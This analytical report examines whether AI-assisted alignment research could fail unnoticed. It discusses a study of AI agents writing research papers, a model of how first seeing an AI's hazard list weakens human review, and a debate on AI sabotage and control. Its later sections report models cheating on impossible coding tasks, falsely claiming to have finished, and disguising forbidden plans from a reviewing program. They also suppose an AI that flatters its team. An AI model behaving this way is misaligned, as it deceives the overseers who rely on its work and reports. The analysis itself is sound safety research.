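The study supports only part of the slop argument. The agents' skill dropped where no score guided them, but their errors were not persuasive. Both reviewers complained that the writing was unclear. Even the AI reviewer the agents consulted never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer could recognise a good one.

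The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, so they could easily recognise a poor answer. The safety team in the scenario lacks this advantage, because nobody has a trusted answer on how to align a superintelligence to check the AI's against.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers who ran the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they warn that this could have affected the design. As a check, they gave one of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, and it made many of the same mistakes. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

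### Will skill carry over?

The most hopeful reply to the slop argument is that an AI good enough at checkable work will become good at the rest too. Bowkis and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in connection with the idea that training on an ever wider range of tasks will lead to this improvement. Models already write well, for instance, though no program can verify good writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people judge writing reliably enough to train a model on their judgements. They think developers would need another method for tasks that people judge unreliably.

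Developers could train an AI on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it would then design better tests. But they would have no direct way to measure whether the skill had carried over, because if they could grade the harder task, they could have trained the AI on it directly.

Kirgis and colleagues found some evidence on each side. In trial runs on the same two questions, Claude Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning wrote much worse papers and skimmed the literature. Extended reasoning therefore improved open-ended research, which supports the hopeful reply, but the agents that had it still failed in the same basic ways.

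### Reviewing what an AI wrote first

In step 3 of the scenario, people review the AI's answer before using it. Umair Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a theory of why such a review might catch very little. He writes about safety engineering, in which specialists list the ways a product could hurt somebody. His running example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI might list mechanical faults and collisions but overlook how a person with dementia would react to the robot. A reviewer who starts from that list may then overlook it too.

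Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each an invented value, the share of a reviewer's ability that survives it.

| Mechanism | What happens | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The AI's list sets the reviewer's idea of what counts as a hazard | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | Checking the list takes time away from looking for what is missing | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The reviewer doubts any hazard that the AI didn't mention | 0.7 |
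| Time compression | Managers see a quick draft and shorten the schedule | 0.6 |

The four values multiply to about 0.1. A reviewer who would find 85% of the hazards working alone therefore finds under 9% of those that the AI missed. If the AI found 65% of all the hazards, the two together find 68%, which is worse than the reviewer alone. By Siddique's formula, the AI would have to find about 84% by itself before this arrangement matched the unaided reviewer. (The paper prints 74%, which does not follow from the formula.)

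These figures rest on four values that, according to Siddique, nobody has measured in safety engineering. Siddique calls for experiments to measure them. Multiplying the values may also exaggerate the effect, because the mechanisms could overlap. For example, a reviewer with less time will look for fewer missing hazards, and the model may count that loss twice. The consultant experiment, in which GPT-4 made people more likely to recommend the wrong brand, suggests that the direction of the effect is right but doesn't show its size.

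Siddique proposes that people write their own analysis first and then ask the AI to find gaps. With his invented values, they would find 90% of the hazards. This works only if people can produce a decent analysis by themselves, and the safety team in the scenario can't.

### Sabotage and warnings

Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of methods for controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers, accepted much of Wentworth's criticism of those methods. He still thought that deliberate sabotage by early powerful AI deserved a substantial share of safety research. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their real disagreement, which was over how likely such sabotage is and how hard it would be to prevent, but had not argued it out.

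Honest mistakes and sabotage would be hard to tell apart from outside, because a saboteur would also hand over plausible research with a flaw in it. Shlegeris noted that they call for somewhat different techniques. Monitoring may catch an AI that hides its intentions, but an honest mistake involves no hidden intention to detect.

Another reader praised the argument but thought it gave too little weight to a good outcome. AI systems weaker than superintelligence might produce convincing evidence that racing to build it is dangerous, and people who believed the evidence would be more careful. Someone else replied that competition between developers would probably outweigh the fear. The hopeful reader's case is helped by the fact that danger is easier to demonstrate than safety. One reproducible failure is enough to discredit a safety method, whereas a claim that the method always works has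 to cover every situation.

### How honest the failure would be

In one of Wentworth's variants, the AI flatters the team with clever arguments that the researchers' favourite ideas will work. The same document could come from an honest failure, in which the AI is looking for the truth and shares the team's mistake, or from something closer to reward hacking, in which training has taught it to seek the team's approval.

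If a team asked the AI where its proposal was weakest, an honestly mistaken AI would point to its real doubts, while one that was trying to please the team would choose weaknesses that were easy to answer.

There is evidence that present models do some of both. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished its task in 29% of samples. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent only resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied reported their failures openly.

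Bowkis and colleagues exclude only scheming from their scenario, so the scenario includes an AI that exploits its reviewers' weaknesses to win approval. Some of the danger they describe is therefore not honest failure in this report's sense.

### What a scenario can establish

A scenario can show that a series of events is possible, that no step requires malice, and which steps the outcome depends on. It can't show how likely the outcome is. If each of Wentworth's four steps had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 66% chance of happening. At 50% each, the chance would be about 6%. Wentworth offers no measurement to support his judgement that this story is the median path to disaster.

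A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is, because each added detail makes it more vivid but less likely. Wentworth partly avoids this by listing variants, such as one where the company never asks its safety team and another where it implements a simplified version of the team's solution. Some variant is more likely to happen than any particular one, and showing that one would not happen does not rule out the others.

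The claim that reviewers would miss the errors is hard to test directly, because sound research and research with a well-hidden flaw look the same to them. But the last step depends on a company's decision to build a system on an answer that nobody has been able to check. The company could decide not to build it, even if it didn't know whether the answer was wrong.
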